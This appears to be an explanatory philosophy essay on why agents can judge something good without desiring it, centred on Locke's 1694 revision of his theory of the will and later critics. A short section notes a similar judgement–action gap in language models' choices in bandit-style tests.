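# The gap between recognised value and motivating desire: why agents can judge a greater good without pursuing it

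## What does it mean to recognise a good without wanting it?

People can sincerely judge that something is good and feel no desire for it. Philosophers have argued about this mismatch and related ones since Plato. Psychologists study how people's choices differ from their stated values, and since 2024 artificial intelligence researchers have reported a similar split in language models. The English philosopher John Locke gives a classic illustration in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding*, in a chapter he reworked for the second edition of 1694. He describes one man who finds satisfaction in sensual pleasure and another who finds it in knowledge. Each admits that the other's pursuit brings great pleasure, but does not want it for himself.

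The scholar knows what he is missing. Locke adds that he has tasted good food and wine and enjoyed them, but this never made him seek more. When hunger makes him uneasy, he eats whatever wholesome food comes his way, perhaps with great indifference. The epicure will open a book if he is ashamed or hopes to impress his mistress. Hunger and shame give each man a new reason to pursue the other's pleasure without changing his view of how good it is.

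Locke explained the gap by saying that a good moves a person only to the extent that he takes it to be part of his own happiness. Whether that is right depends heavily on what "desire" and "good" mean, and writers on the subject use both words in incompatible ways.

### Judgement, desire, motivation and will

A *value judgement* is an agent's own verdict that something is good, or better than an alternative, whatever the agent feels or does about it. People who say "I know I really ought to" sometimes mean only that most people would say so, which the moral philosopher R. M. Hare called using "ought" in inverted commas. A value judgement can be about one respect, such as health, or about what is best overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) gives the case of Jimmy, who picks chocolate mousse over dry cereal although he judges the cereal healthier. This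 isn't puzzling, because he thinks the mousse is the better dessert overall. Joseph, however, does one thing while convinced that another would be better all things considered, which does need explaining.

Desire is harder to define. If Nora desires tea, she will typically make some, find the thought of it pleasant, keep thinking about it and judge it a good idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) sorts the main theories by which of these effects they treat as essential. On the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Rival theories instead emphasise pleasure, attention or the role a thing plays in learning from reward. An old view, perhaps held by Socrates, holds that desiring something is the same as believing it good.

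That last view rules out the gap by definition, since the scholar who judges wine good would thereby want it. Later philosophers who tie desire to goodness have mostly been more careful. Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie hold that to desire a thing is for it to *appear* good, which is different from believing it good, so a person can believe something is good without it appearing that way to them. It is therefore better to define desire in a way that leaves open whether people want what they judge good. A *motivating desire* is a state that inclines an agent, more or less strongly, to act to bring something about. This definition stays close to the action-based theory and requires no particular feeling. The *judgement-desire gap* is any mismatch between how good an agent judges something to be and how strongly the agent is inclined to pursue it.

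A desire also need not be active all the time. Ben may want new skates for three months but think of them only now and then. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a standing desire, while an occurrent desire is one that is playing some part in the person's mind at the moment. So feeling no pull right now is weak evidence that someone has no desire.

*Motivation* is the broader term and covers whatever moves an agent to act. On the Humean view, a belief can do this only together with a desire. Opponents of this view think that a moral belief can move a person directly or produce the desire that does, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) explains. Motivational internalists hold that a sincere value judgement necessarily brings some motivation, at least in a rational agent, and motivational externalists deny this.

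Locke defined the *will* as the mind's power to begin or hold back an action by preferring one or the other, and he took care to distinguish it from desire. If someone he could not refuse obliged him to plead with a third person, he could will the speech while wanting it to fail. A person can also will only their own actions but can desire almost anything. A man might prefer flying to walking, for example, but nobody wills to fly. For Locke, the person does the choosing and the will is their ability to choose, so he warned against picturing it as a small agent inside them that gives or takes orders.

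### Good, good for me, and what I ought to do now

Suppose someone is thinking of giving money to a development charity. She may judge that the gift would be a good thing and still ask whether making it would be good for *her*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* treats this as an open question even once she has decided that the gift is morally good. If her rent is due tomorrow, she may also conclude that she ought not to make the gift today, even though she thinks it good.

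Judging that something is good, that it is good for someone, and that one ought to do it are three different judgements. "It is good that you came" evaluates a state of affairs, and philosophers call this goodness *simpliciter*, or good without qualification. "It is good for him to talk to her" is about how one person's life goes. "I ought to do it now" is a verdict on an action, and belongs with words like "right" and "reason". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) describes the main attempts to connect them. Classical consequentialists say that people ought always to do whatever would make things go best. Universal egoists say that each person ought to do whatever would be best for that person. Both are substantive theories that their opponents reject, so knowing what the words mean is not enough to infer one judgement from another.

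Locke says that the scholar has himself enjoyed wine and the epicure's other pleasures, so the scholar seems to accept that they would be good for him too. If he judged only that they were good for epicures, his indifference would need no explanation, just as a man with no children can admit that the local school is excellent without wanting to use it. But Locke never says that the scholar thinks he ought to put down his book and drink, or thinks that an evening of wine would be better overall than an evening of study. The example therefore shows a man unmoved by something he counts as a great good, but not a man acting against his own judgement about what to do.

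### Three forms of the gap

In what seems the mildest form, a person recognises a good but has no desire for it at all. The philosopher Sigrún Svavarsdóttir gives the example of someone who judges the Icelandic sagas valuable without being emotionally or motivationally invested in them. Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, points out that a person can in principle judge any number of things valuable but can care about only a limited number. He draws on Samuel Scheffler's account, in which *valuing* something for its own sake means believing it good, being open to a range of emotions about it, experiencing those emotions as merited, and treating it as a source of reasons when deciding what to do. The person in Svavarsdóttir's example meets only the first condition. Kubala argues that people can also care about something without judging it valuable. His example is Rafael, who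 gets caught up in a football tournament, follows the matches and grieves when Germany loses, but still says when asked that following football is not a worthwhile pursuit.

It is hard to be sure that someone wholly lacks a desire, even in severe depression, which seems the most obvious case. Yu argues in *Well‑Being, Depression, and Desire* that depressed people with no feelings at all plausibly still have dispositions to act and to feel, which the depression masks.

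In the second form, the desire exists but is weaker than the judged worth of its object. A man with a bad back may think that fixing it would do him far more good than a holiday, yet want it only somewhat more. Calling his desire too weak assumes some way of comparing a desire with a judgement, and decision theory offers one. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that a consistent enough set of preferences, including preferences between gambles, determines how strong each preference is relative to the others. If the man would give up the holiday for a treatment only if it works at least half the time, he wants a healthy back twice as much as the holiday (1 ÷ 0.5 = 2). He can also be asked when the swap would be *better*, leaving aside what he feels like doing. If he answers that the treatment would be worth the holiday as long as it had at least a one-in-ten chance of working,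 he judges a healthy back to be worth ten times as much as the holiday (1 ÷ 0.1 = 10), although he wants it only twice as much.

The calculation is idealised, because one evening's choices are a noisy measure of what someone wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a parent's readiness to act for a child's welfare varies with mood and tiredness, although it seems wrong to say that the parent wants the child's welfare less when sleepy.

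The third form is *akrasia*, the Greek word for weakness of will, which means intentionally acting against one's own judgement of what is better. On the usual account, the person has some desire to do the better thing but a stronger desire to do something else. For example, someone judges that it is time to get off the couch and grade papers, and would quite like to have them done, but goes on watching television. The person need not feel any inner turmoil. J. L. Austin remarked that "we often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse," and described helping himself to two portions of an ice-cream dessert that had been cut to provide one per guest.

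| Form of the gap | What the person judges | What the person wants | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No desire | This is a real good | Nothing in that direction | Thinks the Icelandic sagas are great literature and never feels like opening one |
| Desire weaker than judged worth | This is far better than that | This, but only a little more than that | Thinks a sound back is worth ten holidays and wants it about as much as two |
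| Akrasia | The other option is better overall | The other option somewhat, this one more | Watches television when it is time to grade papers |

The man with the bad back also shows how the second form turns into the third. If a treatment is certain to work, he chooses it over a holiday, because judgement and desire both favour it. If it works only a quarter of the time, he should still choose it by his own judgement, which values it at two and a half holidays (0.25 × 10). But he takes the holiday, because by the strength of his desire the treatment is worth only half of one (0.25 × 2). The gap between his judgement and his desire exists in both cases, but it changes his choice only when the treatment is unlikely to work.

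Donald Davidson, whose 1970 paper shaped the modern debate, gave akrasia a definition in three parts. A person acts akratically in doing *b* if he does *b* intentionally, believes that some alternative *a* is open to him, and judges that, all things considered, *a* would be better. Nothing in the definition requires any desire for *a*, so a person could have the first form of the gap and the third together. Davidson then set out two principles that together seem to make akrasia impossible:

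- If someone wants to do *a* more than *b*, and believes himself free to do either, he will intentionally do *a* if he intentionally does either.
- If someone judges that it would be better to do *a* than *b*, he wants to do *a* more than *b*.

The principles link judgement to desire and desire to action. Davidson kept both, and tried to make room for akrasia by distinguishing what a person judges better "all things considered" from what he judges better outright. But only akrasia even appears to conflict with them. The saga-respecter has never judged that reading sagas tonight would be better than everything else she might do. The man with the bad back who wants treatment a little more than a holiday has his desires in the right order, and the second principle concerns only their order. So someone who agreed with Socrates that people never knowingly take the worse course would still have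 to explain Locke's scholar.

### The same distinction in machines

In machine learning, a *reward function* is a rule that gives each outcome or action a number. The designers of a cleaning robot might give it one point for each patch of floor it cleans and subtract five whenever it bumps into furniture. A *policy* is the rule by which the robot chooses what to do, and in modern systems it is usually a network of many adjustable numbers. During training, a program lets the robot act, adds up the points, and adjusts the network's numbers so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Engineers can then delete the reward function, and the robot will go on cleaning as before. The reward function shaped the policy without becoming part of it, which is a reason not to assume that a machine "wants" its reward. Researchers also use reward functions to describe what an agent, human or artificial,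 appears to be pursuing.

A *language model* is a large neural network that developers first train to predict the next word or word fragment in a vast amount of text. Further training, often with rewards for good answers, turns it into an assistant. Its policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible next fragment, given the text so far. When developers connect its output to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, the model works as an agent. Many models also produce *written reasoning*, in which they work through a problem before answering. This reasoning is output like the rest of the text, and it can influence the answer, but it doesn't necessarily record what determined the answer.

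A machine, too, can represent an outcome as good without being disposed to bring it about. A programmer could write a chess program that rates every legal move, prints the ratings and then plays a move at random. Language models can show a similar gap without anyone designing it, though in the tests described here the "good" is only a score in a game. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Schmied and colleagues had a model choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, first working out a score for each in its written reasoning and then acting on the scores. They found 89% of the written reasoning correct, but still describe a gap between what the model worked out and what it did. In a three-option version of the test in *PaperGuide* (2026), when the small open model Qwen 2.5 7B had correctly identified the best option, it chose that option 42% of the time, compared with the 33% expected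 from choosing at random.

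## Why did Locke conclude that a greater good moves us only as part of our happiness?

Locke had not always thought that someone could recognise a greater good and stay unmoved by it. In the first edition of the *Essay*, which appeared in 1689, he took it for granted that the greater good determines the will. He changed his mind in 1693 while preparing the second edition, and the scholar and the epicure come from the passages he wrote then. In a note to readers of that edition, Locke describes most of his additions as confirming or clarifying what he had already said. The one exception he names is Book II, chapter 21, where he admits to having changed his view of what finally settles a person's choice. (Section numbers such as §43 refer to that chapter in Peter Nidditch's critical edition. The free Project Gutenberg text numbers the same sections one or two higher from about §39 on.)

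### Molyneux's objection

In the first edition, to will an action is to prefer it, and to prefer it is to be more pleased with it than with the alternative. What people prefer depends on what is better. *Does Locke Have an Akrasia Problem?* (Moauro and Rickless, 2019) quotes the original §29, where Locke wrote that "the greater Good is that alone which determines the Will." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke On Freedom* points out that in his more careful sentences Locke wrote that the *appearance* of greater good does this. So people could still choose badly, but only because they were mistaken about what was good. They might underrate a pleasure because it was far off, or wrongly expect bloodletting to ease their gout.

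Locke asked his friend William Molyneux, a natural philosopher in Dublin, to find fault with the book before he reissued it. In a letter of 22 December 1692, printed in the 1823 *Works of Locke*, Molyneux replied that the discussion of liberty was "so wonderfully fine spun" that the whole question seemed to vanish. He also complained that Locke seemed to trace all sins to the understanding and none to a depraved will. It seemed harsh to him that a man should go to hell "because he understands no better than he does."

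Suppose a man gives up heaven for a life of debauchery. On Locke's first-edition account, he must have thought debauchery would bring him more pleasure overall. He was mistaken, but it is hard to see why God should punish him for that any more than for a mistake in arithmetic.

Locke did not give in at once. He replied in January 1693 that he too had found the discussion over-subtle, and had kept it only because friends persuaded him to. He had shown it to an Arminian, a Protestant who believed people are free to accept or refuse God's grace, and even he had admitted that he could take the argument no further. Locke also refused to argue about liberty from its consequences. He wrote that he could not see how human freedom fitted with an all-powerful and all-knowing God, though he was fully persuaded of both.

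By July Locke had reread the chapter and noticed that he had written "things" in one place where he should have written "actions". He told Molyneux that correcting this word had led him to "a new view of things." He doesn't explain how, but the correction probably led him to separate willing, which concerns only a person's own actions, from preferring. He could then no longer assume that whatever prospect pleases people more will also move them to act, and he had to ask what does. Alexander Campbell Fraser, who edited Locke's *Essay concerning Human Understanding* in 1894, counts eleven sections that Locke dropped and thirty-five that replaced them.

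It is uncertain how much of this was due to Molyneux. Moauro and Rickless think Locke took the objection seriously and wanted to allow for people who act against their own judgement. The letters fit this reading, since Locke hoped the new view would satisfy Molyneux. But he also told Molyneux that he had been dissatisfied with his own conclusion, and in his note to readers he credits "a closer inspection into the working of men's minds."

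### How a good comes to move someone

Locke defines good as whatever tends to cause or increase pleasure in us or to reduce pain, and evil as whatever does the opposite (II.xx.2). He describes the fullest happiness as the greatest pleasure we are capable of, and the lowest degree of happiness as freedom from all pain together with as much present pleasure as a person needs to be content (§42). The lowest degree matters most for the scholar, who can be happy while lacking many pleasures.

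Locke calls any pain of the body or disquiet of the mind *uneasiness*, and he describes desire as the uneasiness of lacking some absent good (§31). He wavers over whether desire *is* this uneasiness or merely always comes with it. Either way, people are in pain for an absent good exactly as much as they desire it. Uneasiness may be as plain as thirst, or it may be part of fear, anger, envy or shame (§39).

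Someone who is satisfied carries on as before, and only uneasiness makes him change course (§29). Most people have several uneasinesses at once, and they ordinarily act on the most pressing one they think they can remove (§40). Locke adds the last condition because nobody attempts what he believes impossible, so even a terrible pain will not move someone who thinks it incurable. He writes "ordinarily" because people can usually hold off acting on a desire while they examine it.

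The uneasiness that moves a person to act may have little to do with what they think important. Hunger, cold, weariness and sleepiness keep coming back, and habit and fashion add what Locke calls the "itch after honour, power, or riches." As soon as a person relieves one uneasiness, another replaces it (§45).

Locke seems to use "determine" to mean something close to "cause". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects the verbs he uses for uneasiness, including pushing, driving, spurring and laying hold of the will. These verbs suggest a force acting on the mind and not just a goal the person has in view, although Locke may not have thought that the force makes any particular choice inevitable.

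Locke argues in §43 that an absent good causes uneasiness and excites someone's desire only so far as that person takes it to make "a necessary part of his happiness." This is the *happiness condition*. The person must think that he could not be happy without the good, not just that it would make him happier, as wine might make the scholar happier.

The happiness that moves a person is his own, and people find happiness in different places because they enjoy different things. Locke compares trying to delight everyone with riches or glory to trying to feed everyone on cheese or lobsters (§55). Someone can still be mistaken in thinking a good unnecessary to his happiness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke* explains that Locke separated the happiness people get from satisfying any particular desire from "true happiness", which depends on how God will judge them.

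### An example with numbers

Locke never tried to measure pleasures and pains, so the numbers in this example are a reconstruction. They put both on a single scale, which his definition of good seems to allow. Suppose the scholar judges that an evening of fine wine would be a good of 50, but thinks he can be perfectly happy without it. He has mild hunger, a pain of 10, and an ache in his joints, a pain of 30, which he believes nothing can cure.

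| What he lacks | How great a good he judges it | Necessary to his happiness? | Desire | Can he get it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An evening of fine wine | 50 | No | 0 | Yes |
| Relief from hunger | 10 | Yes | 10 | Yes |
| Relief from the ache | 30 | Yes | 30 | No |

On the first-edition account, he should go for the wine, since it is the greatest good within his reach. On the second-edition account, the wine is not among the things that could move him. Neither is the ache, because he thinks he can do nothing about it. So his hunger of 10 moves him to get up and eat some bread, even though the pleasure of the wine is five times as large.

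The happiness condition can be partly met. Locke writes that desire responds to a good "or so much of it" as the person takes to be necessary, so the scholar might count only some of the pleasure of wine as part of his happiness. If he counts a tenth of it, his desire for wine is 5 and he still eats the bread. He chooses the wine only if he counts more than a fifth of it (10 ÷ 50 = 0.2). Read this way, the condition also covers the man with the bad back, who wants a cure less than he judges it to be worth. Locke thought people could close such gaps by considering a good carefully until their desire was in proportion to its value (§46).

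### Is seeing the greater good enough?

Locke offers several arguments that seeing a greater good does not by itself move anyone, beginning with ordinary experience. You can convince a man that plenty is better than poverty, but as long as he is content to be poor, he does nothing about it (§35). Locke's drunkard knows that drink is harming him and still goes to the tavern.

Locke also argues from the way God designed the body (§34). If merely thinking about survival and children had been enough to make people eat and reproduce, God would not have needed to give them hunger and lust. Locke takes St Paul's remark that it is better to marry than to burn to show that a little burning pushes people harder than the prospect of a greater pleasure attracts them. But God might have added hunger as a safeguard. If parents threaten to take away their son's games when he neglects his homework, it doesn't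 follow that he would never have done any without the threat. The argument shows at most that thinking about a good is not reliable enough to keep people alive.

His best evidence comes from religion (§§37–38). Many Christians admit that the eternal joys of heaven are possible, and even probable, yet take no steps towards them. If the greater good in view determined the will, they would never stop pursuing heaven. Riches and honour may be easier to get, but they are finite, and even a chance of an infinite good outweighs them. They would also never stop thinking about heaven, because people can direct their thoughts as well as their limbs. But they do stop, so something other than the greater good in view must determine their will.

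The argument requires only the possibility of heaven, not firm faith in it. A defender of the first edition could answer that these people give distant pleasures less weight when they judge them. Suppose someone counts each year's joy as worth 5% less than the joy of the year before. Eternal joy starting today is then worth only 20 years of joy at today's value (1 ÷ 0.05 = 20). If it starts in forty years, it is worth about 2.6 years (20 × 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 2.6). Such a person could neglect heaven without going against his own judgement.

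Locke's believers, however, cannot deny that heaven would far surpass all the good on earth (§44), and someone who valued heaven at only two or three good years would not sincerely agree. The explanation that they hope to repent on their deathbeds is harder to rule out, because someone who expects to do that can value heaven as highly as Locke likes and still put off pursuing it.

Even if the heaven argument works, it shows only what does *not* move people, so Locke turns to pain to show that uneasiness does. People let infinite good slip from their minds, but he observes that a violent bodily pain, a passionate love or an impatient desire for revenge holds their whole attention for as long as it lasts (§38). He allows that some people resist pain, since he writes in §57 that torture turns people away from their religion "for the most part".

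Locke also has a weaker, more abstract argument. He says that only uneasiness is present, and that it is against the nature of things for what is absent to act where it is not (§37), so a future pleasure can't move anyone now. But he admits that the *thought* of a future pleasure can be in the mind now. He replies that until the thought raises a desire, it is an object of "bare unactive speculation." This is what he set out to prove, so the point about absence hasn't helped him. It also doesn't refute the careful version of his earlier view, since the appearance of a greater good is as present to the mind as any pain.

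All these arguments raise the question of how much "uneasiness" covers. Someone who hears that an old friend is in town and cheerfully walks over to see him does not seem to be in any pain. Locke could say that the walker must have felt some slight disquiet. In §39 he finds desire and fear even in joy, because people enjoying themselves want it to last and fear losing it. But if every motive counts as uneasiness, however pleasant it feels, then "uneasiness moves us" means little more than "desire moves us". That is enough to explain why the scholar, who has no desire for the wine, leaves it alone, but it does not support Locke's explanation of *why* he has no desire for it, which depends on desire being painful.

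### Why pain always moves people and an absent good may not

Locke thinks that people want only to be happy, so he has to explain why a small pain moves them when a large missing pleasure often doesn't. He argues that even the lowest degree of happiness requires freedom from pain, and that a little pain is enough to spoil the pleasures a person already has (§36). On this account, any pain, such as a toothache, makes a person unhappy whatever else he has, so he wants relief. No particular pleasure is necessary in the same way, because someone without wine, for example, can find his happiness in something else.

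This claim is about desire, which does not always lead to action. A man with gout wants to be rid of the pain in his feet, but will do nothing about it if he fears the cure would drive the disease to a more vital part of his body (§30).

Locke argues that absent goods do not hurt us in proportion to their size, as pains do. If they did, we would be "constantly and infinitely miserable," because there is no limit to the happiness we lack (§44). A man enjoying a good dinner, for example, could always have had a better one. Yet once people are free of pain, "a few degrees of pleasure in a succession of ordinary enjoyments" will content them, so the countless other pleasures they might have had cannot be hurting them much.

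This is a good argument against the idea that every absent good hurts in proportion to its size, but it does not establish Locke's happiness condition. Every absent good might cause some pain and the total still be small. If the best pleasure a man lacks causes him a pain of 4, the next best 2, the next 1, and so on forever, halving each time, the pains add up to only 8. He would then have some desire for every good he recognised and still be tolerably happy, though not happy by Locke's strict definition. The argument also assumes that desire is painful. Someone who can want things cheerfully, like the man off to see his friend, can want any number of them without being miserable.

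The comparison between pain and absent good is also unfair. Locke compares a pain that someone feels now with a pleasure they are only thinking about, so the two differ in time as well as in kind. Present pleasures do motivate people, and Locke himself says that satisfaction is their motive for continuing what they are doing (§29). Distant pains often fail to move people, as with the drunkard who can see poverty and illness coming and drinks anyway.

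In a one-paragraph summary of the theory that he sent to Molyneux in August 1693, Locke wrote that evil always moves desire because freedom from pain is always a necessary part of happiness. That explanation works for evils people already feel. But a future pain, like a future pleasure, has to make them uneasy now before it can move them, for instance by frightening them. So some of the difference Locke sees between pain and pleasure is really a difference between present and future.

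The happiness condition is also hard to reconcile with love for other people. In the same correspondence, Molyneux describes his only child, a boy of nearly four whose mother had died, and writes that his "whole study" will be to educate him for happiness in this life and the next. Locke would have to say that the boy's happiness had become part of Molyneux's own. In a sense it had, since Molyneux would surely have been wretched if the boy had turned out badly. But he would have been wretched because he already loved his son and wanted him to do well. If so, the desire came first and made the boy's welfare necessary to his father's happiness.

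### Did the new theory answer Molyneux?

Molyneux thought it did, and replied in September 1693 that he believed Locke's scheme "very just" and looked forward to seeing the new edition. The theory does deal with part of his complaint. The man who gives up heaven for debauchery may have known that heaven was the greater good, but acted to relieve the uneasiness he felt at the time.

Yet Locke says in §60 that people often fail to desire the greatest absent good because they wrongly judge that they can be happy without it. If they came to see that virtue and religion were necessary to their happiness, their choices would change greatly. So they are right about how great a good heaven is but wrong about whether they need it, and God still seems to be punishing them for a failure of understanding. Blaming their uneasiness instead would hardly make the punishment fairer, since, as the Stanford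 Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, people often have no control over what pains them or how much.

Locke answers that people can usually stop and think before they act on a desire, and are at fault if they don't (§47). Fraser argues in his notes that Locke's revised account, like his original one, makes each choice a natural effect of whatever state the person is in. In his view, Locke was not entitled to add a power to suspend desire, because a person whose uneasiness causes his choices cannot also hold back from acting on it.

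## Is taking a good as part of one's happiness a judgement, a feeling or a habit?

According to Locke's happiness condition, people desire an absent good only if they take it to be a necessary part of their happiness. He never explains exactly what this "taking" is. In §43 and §68 he describes it as *judging* the good necessary. A person judges that he needs something, this judgement raises a desire, and the desire moves him. Judgement then still governs the will, though less directly than in the first edition. Locke even adds to §48, in the fifth edition of 1706, that a person's own judgement of what is best for him to do always determines what he wills.

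If that is a complete account, Locke's revised theory is still close to the one Molyneux attacked, and it has trouble explaining the drunkard, one of the main examples Locke used to support the revision.

### The drunkard

In §35 Locke describes a man who sees that drink is ruining his health and draining his money, and that if he carries on he won't be able to afford even the drink. He admits that health and plenty, and perhaps the joys of heaven, are worth far more than a glass of wine and the idle talk of his drinking club. Between bouts he resolves to stay sober. But at the usual hour he feels thirsty and misses his friends, so he goes to the tavern, secretly promising himself that this is the last time. Locke compares him to Medea in Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, who sees and approves the better course but follows the worse.

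The scholar in Locke's other example has no desire for wine, but the drunkard does want to be sober, or he would not make resolutions. By the happiness condition, he must therefore take sobriety to be part of his happiness. But Locke measures both good and happiness by pleasure and pain, so it is hard to see how relief from thirst could matter more to the man's happiness than sobriety, which he admits is a far greater good.

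To illustrate the difficulty, suppose the drunkard judges sobriety to be a good of 100 and feels his thirst as a pain of 20. If he takes sobriety to be part of his happiness, and wants it as much as he values it, his desire for it is 100 and he stays at home. If he does not take it to be part of his happiness, his desire is 0 and he never resolves to stay sober. Since he does resolve to stay sober but then goes to the tavern, his desire for sobriety must be between 0 and 20.

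### Why does he go to the tavern?

In 1990 Ezio Vailati suggested that satisfaction with one's present state dulls the desire for absent goods. But as Moauro and Rickless point out, Locke's drunkard isn't satisfied. He goes out because he is thirsty and lonely. Vailati's suggestion works better for Locke's man who is content to be poor. Even there, Locke may mean by satisfaction only the absence of uneasiness, in which case it can't explain why the man feels no uneasiness.

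In *Locke and the Problem of Weakness of the Will*, Glauser distinguishes judging that a good is great from judging that one's happiness depends on it. People who make only the first judgement desire the good too little or not at all. If they deliberated fully, they would see that they needed it to be happy, and their desire would rise to match its worth. So on Glauser's reading, people act against their judgement of the greater good only when they have not deliberated or have stopped too soon. He calls this a relatively mild form of akrasia.

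Glauser also explains the troublesome sentence in §48. Locke told the Dutch theologian Philipp van Limborch that a *last judgement*, a verdict that something is better to do here and now, comes immediately before every act of will, even a sudden impulse. The drunkard can therefore think sobriety far better and still judge, as he sets off, that it is better to go to the tavern now. Moauro and Rickless accept this and add that the last judgement reflects whichever desires are strongest at the time. If so, §48 does not return to the view that judgements of value determine the will.

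Glauser's account still gives the drunkard a desire of either 0 or 100. Moauro and Rickless object that the drunkard's resolutions show he already makes the judgement Glauser says he lacks, that his happiness depends on sobriety. A defender of Glauser could answer that the drunkard counts only part of the good of sobriety as necessary, as the scholar might with wine. But then it is unclear why he counts so small a part, when he knows that drinking is ruining him.

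Moauro and Rickless proposed instead that the drunkard judges sobriety necessary to his future happiness and relief from thirst necessary to his happiness now. On their original view, only judgements about present happiness raise desires directly. A future good can move someone only once he has made the steps towards it part of his present happiness, for instance by coming to enjoy them. The drunkard has begun to do this, which is why he makes resolutions. But his thirst, which does not arise from any judgement about value, overpowers him.

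Leisinger (2020) argues in *Locke's Diagnosis of Akrasia* that this view makes people implausibly short-sighted. Someone who books a massage for tomorrow expects to enjoy the massage, but he need not enjoy booking it. Locke writes in §39 that "desire goes with our foresight." Leisinger also objects that the drunkard would be making no mistake. He would be right that he needs sobriety later and that his thirst hurts now, so his only failing would be one of taste.

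Leisinger thinks the drunkard does make a mistake about his happiness as a whole. He judges both sobriety and relief from thirst necessary, much as someone might think a birthday party needs both cake and balloons, but he wrongly ranks relief from thirst as more important. Locke blames "the weak and narrow constitution of our minds", which a present pain can fill, leaving little room for anything absent. Leisinger finds three biases in Locke's text. People favour the present over the future, put escaping pain ahead of gaining pleasure, and settle for small pleasures once they are comfortable.

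Rickless and Moauro, whom Leisinger criticised, replied in *Locke's Diagnosis of Akrasia Revisited* (2024). They argue that Leisinger's drunkard would have to contradict himself knowingly, since for Locke the greater good is whatever does more for one's happiness. They imagine a second drunkard who believes that carousing will bring him great pleasure and do him little harm. This drunkard has misjudged the future and might stop if he knew the facts, but Locke's drunkard already knows them.

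Locke describes the drunkard as keeping the loss of his health in view on the way to the tavern, and promising to reform as he goes. This makes it harder for Leisinger to say that the drunkard changes his mind, ranking his thirst first in the evening and his health first the next morning. Such a change would make him inconsistent over time, but he wouldn't contradict himself at any one moment.

Rickless and Moauro conceded the point about the massage. If a man's judgement that he needs a massage already makes him want one, there is no reason to say he must also form a second desire, for his present happiness, before he books it. They now hold that judgements about future happiness do produce desires of their own, though these are often weaker than the good deserves. The desire to escape a pain always matches the pain in strength, because pain comes with a feeling. The thought of a future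 good comes with no such feeling, so the desire for it may be too weak.

This puts the drunkard's desire for sobriety where it has to be, between 0 and 20. It also means two people could judge that they need sobriety to be happy but want it to very different degrees. The judgement may explain why they want it at all, but something else has to determine how strongly they want it.

### What Locke's critics said instead

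Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz thought the missing element was vividness. In *New Essays on Human Understanding*, a section-by-section reply to Locke finished around 1704 and published in 1765, he held that people pursue the good as it appears to them, but that remote goods often hardly appear to them at all. They think about God, virtue and future happiness mostly in words, as someone doing algebra manipulates symbols without picturing what they stand for. He called these "blind thoughts" and argued that they have little power against a vivid sensation. A drunkard may think about his health only in words while he feels his thirst directly.

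This would explain why he can make resolutions when he isn't thirsty but can't keep them when he is. It also suggests that he should try to picture what drink will do to him. An example in Viljanen (2024), *Locke on Freedom, Moral Agency, and the Space of Reasons*, fits Leibniz's view well, although Viljanen uses it to explain Locke. A man is fretting over an unfinished conference talk when his neighbour calls to invite him over to watch the game and have a few beers. He remembers the hangover he had after their last game night, imagines having another on the day of his talk, feels mild panic and declines.

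But the drunkard presumably has many more hangovers to remember, and he drinks anyway. Leibniz could reply that his thirst is more vivid than those memories, but this explains nothing if "more vivid" just means "better able to move him".

The American theologian Jonathan Edwards rejected Locke's change of mind. In *Freedom of the Will* (1754) he argued that the will always follows the greatest apparent good. Like Locke, he discussed a drunkard. Edwards said that a drunkard with liquor in front of him is choosing between drinking it now and leaving it alone, and will do whichever seems more agreeable at that moment. He counted relief from uneasiness as agreeable, so he did not see Locke's examples as a problem for his view. In his view, reason's judgement of what is best in the long run is one influence on how agreeable an action seems, and other influences can outweigh it.

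The principle applies to the drunkard only because Edwards uses "good" to mean "agreeable". He conceded that finding an action most agreeable is hardly distinct from choosing it, so the principle explains little about why the man chose as he did. The gap between what the man's reason approves and what he finds agreeable remains, and Edwards has only described it in other words.

Isaac Watts, the English minister and hymn writer, denied in an essay of 1732 that uneasiness is the only motive. He argued that a man satisfied with his home and company wills to stay, and that this is as much an act of will as deciding to leave. He thought it would sound profane to say that uneasiness made God create birds and flowers. He also repeated an objection from a Mr Lee, who had published notes on Locke, that uneasiness is a fit motive for animals and the worst of men, whereas the best people act from love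 of doing good.

The example of the satisfied man is a weak objection to Locke, because Locke already says that satisfaction is the motive for carrying on as before. Lee's objection is harder to answer, for the same reason that the example of the man who cheerfully sets off to see an old friend is. But Lee's objection has little bearing on the drunkard, who is plainly uneasy.

Watts also held that the will sometimes determines itself for no further reason. His example was pointing a finger up or down to prove his freedom to a fatalist, when nothing about either direction would settle which he chose. At most this shows that people can choose when their reasons are evenly balanced. The drunkard's reasons are not balanced, since he thinks sobriety far better. If his will goes against his understanding, the blame falls on his will, as Molyneux wanted, and Watts does call such choices "highly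 criminal". But this doesn't explain why the man chooses drink every evening at the usual time.

### How does a recognised good come to move someone?

The methods Locke recommends for bringing desires into line with judgements are good evidence of what he thought was missing when the two did not match.

People can usually *suspend* a desire, holding off from acting on it while they examine whether satisfying it would really make them happy (§47). Locke calls this examination "consulting a guide" (§50). Someone under torture may be unable to do this, but Locke rejects the excuse that people can't govern their passions, because he thinks they can do alone what they could do in front of a prince (§53).

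Holding off from drinking does not itself make anyone want sobriety more, so it helps only if something during the pause changes the balance of desires. Glauser thinks people already know how great the good is and discover during the pause that their happiness depends on it. If so, taking a good as part of one's happiness is a judgement, and careful thought is enough to produce it.

Viljanen also puts judgement first. He argues against Rickless and others who read Locke as a determinist, someone who believes that earlier causes fix every choice. On Viljanen's reading, people who suspend their desires can weigh reasons freely, and their conclusion is not just the effect of their strongest uneasiness. But he adds that someone who has reached the right conclusion may still need to take steps to make himself uneasy about lacking the good. So even on this reading, a person can finish judging a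 good without yet desiring it.

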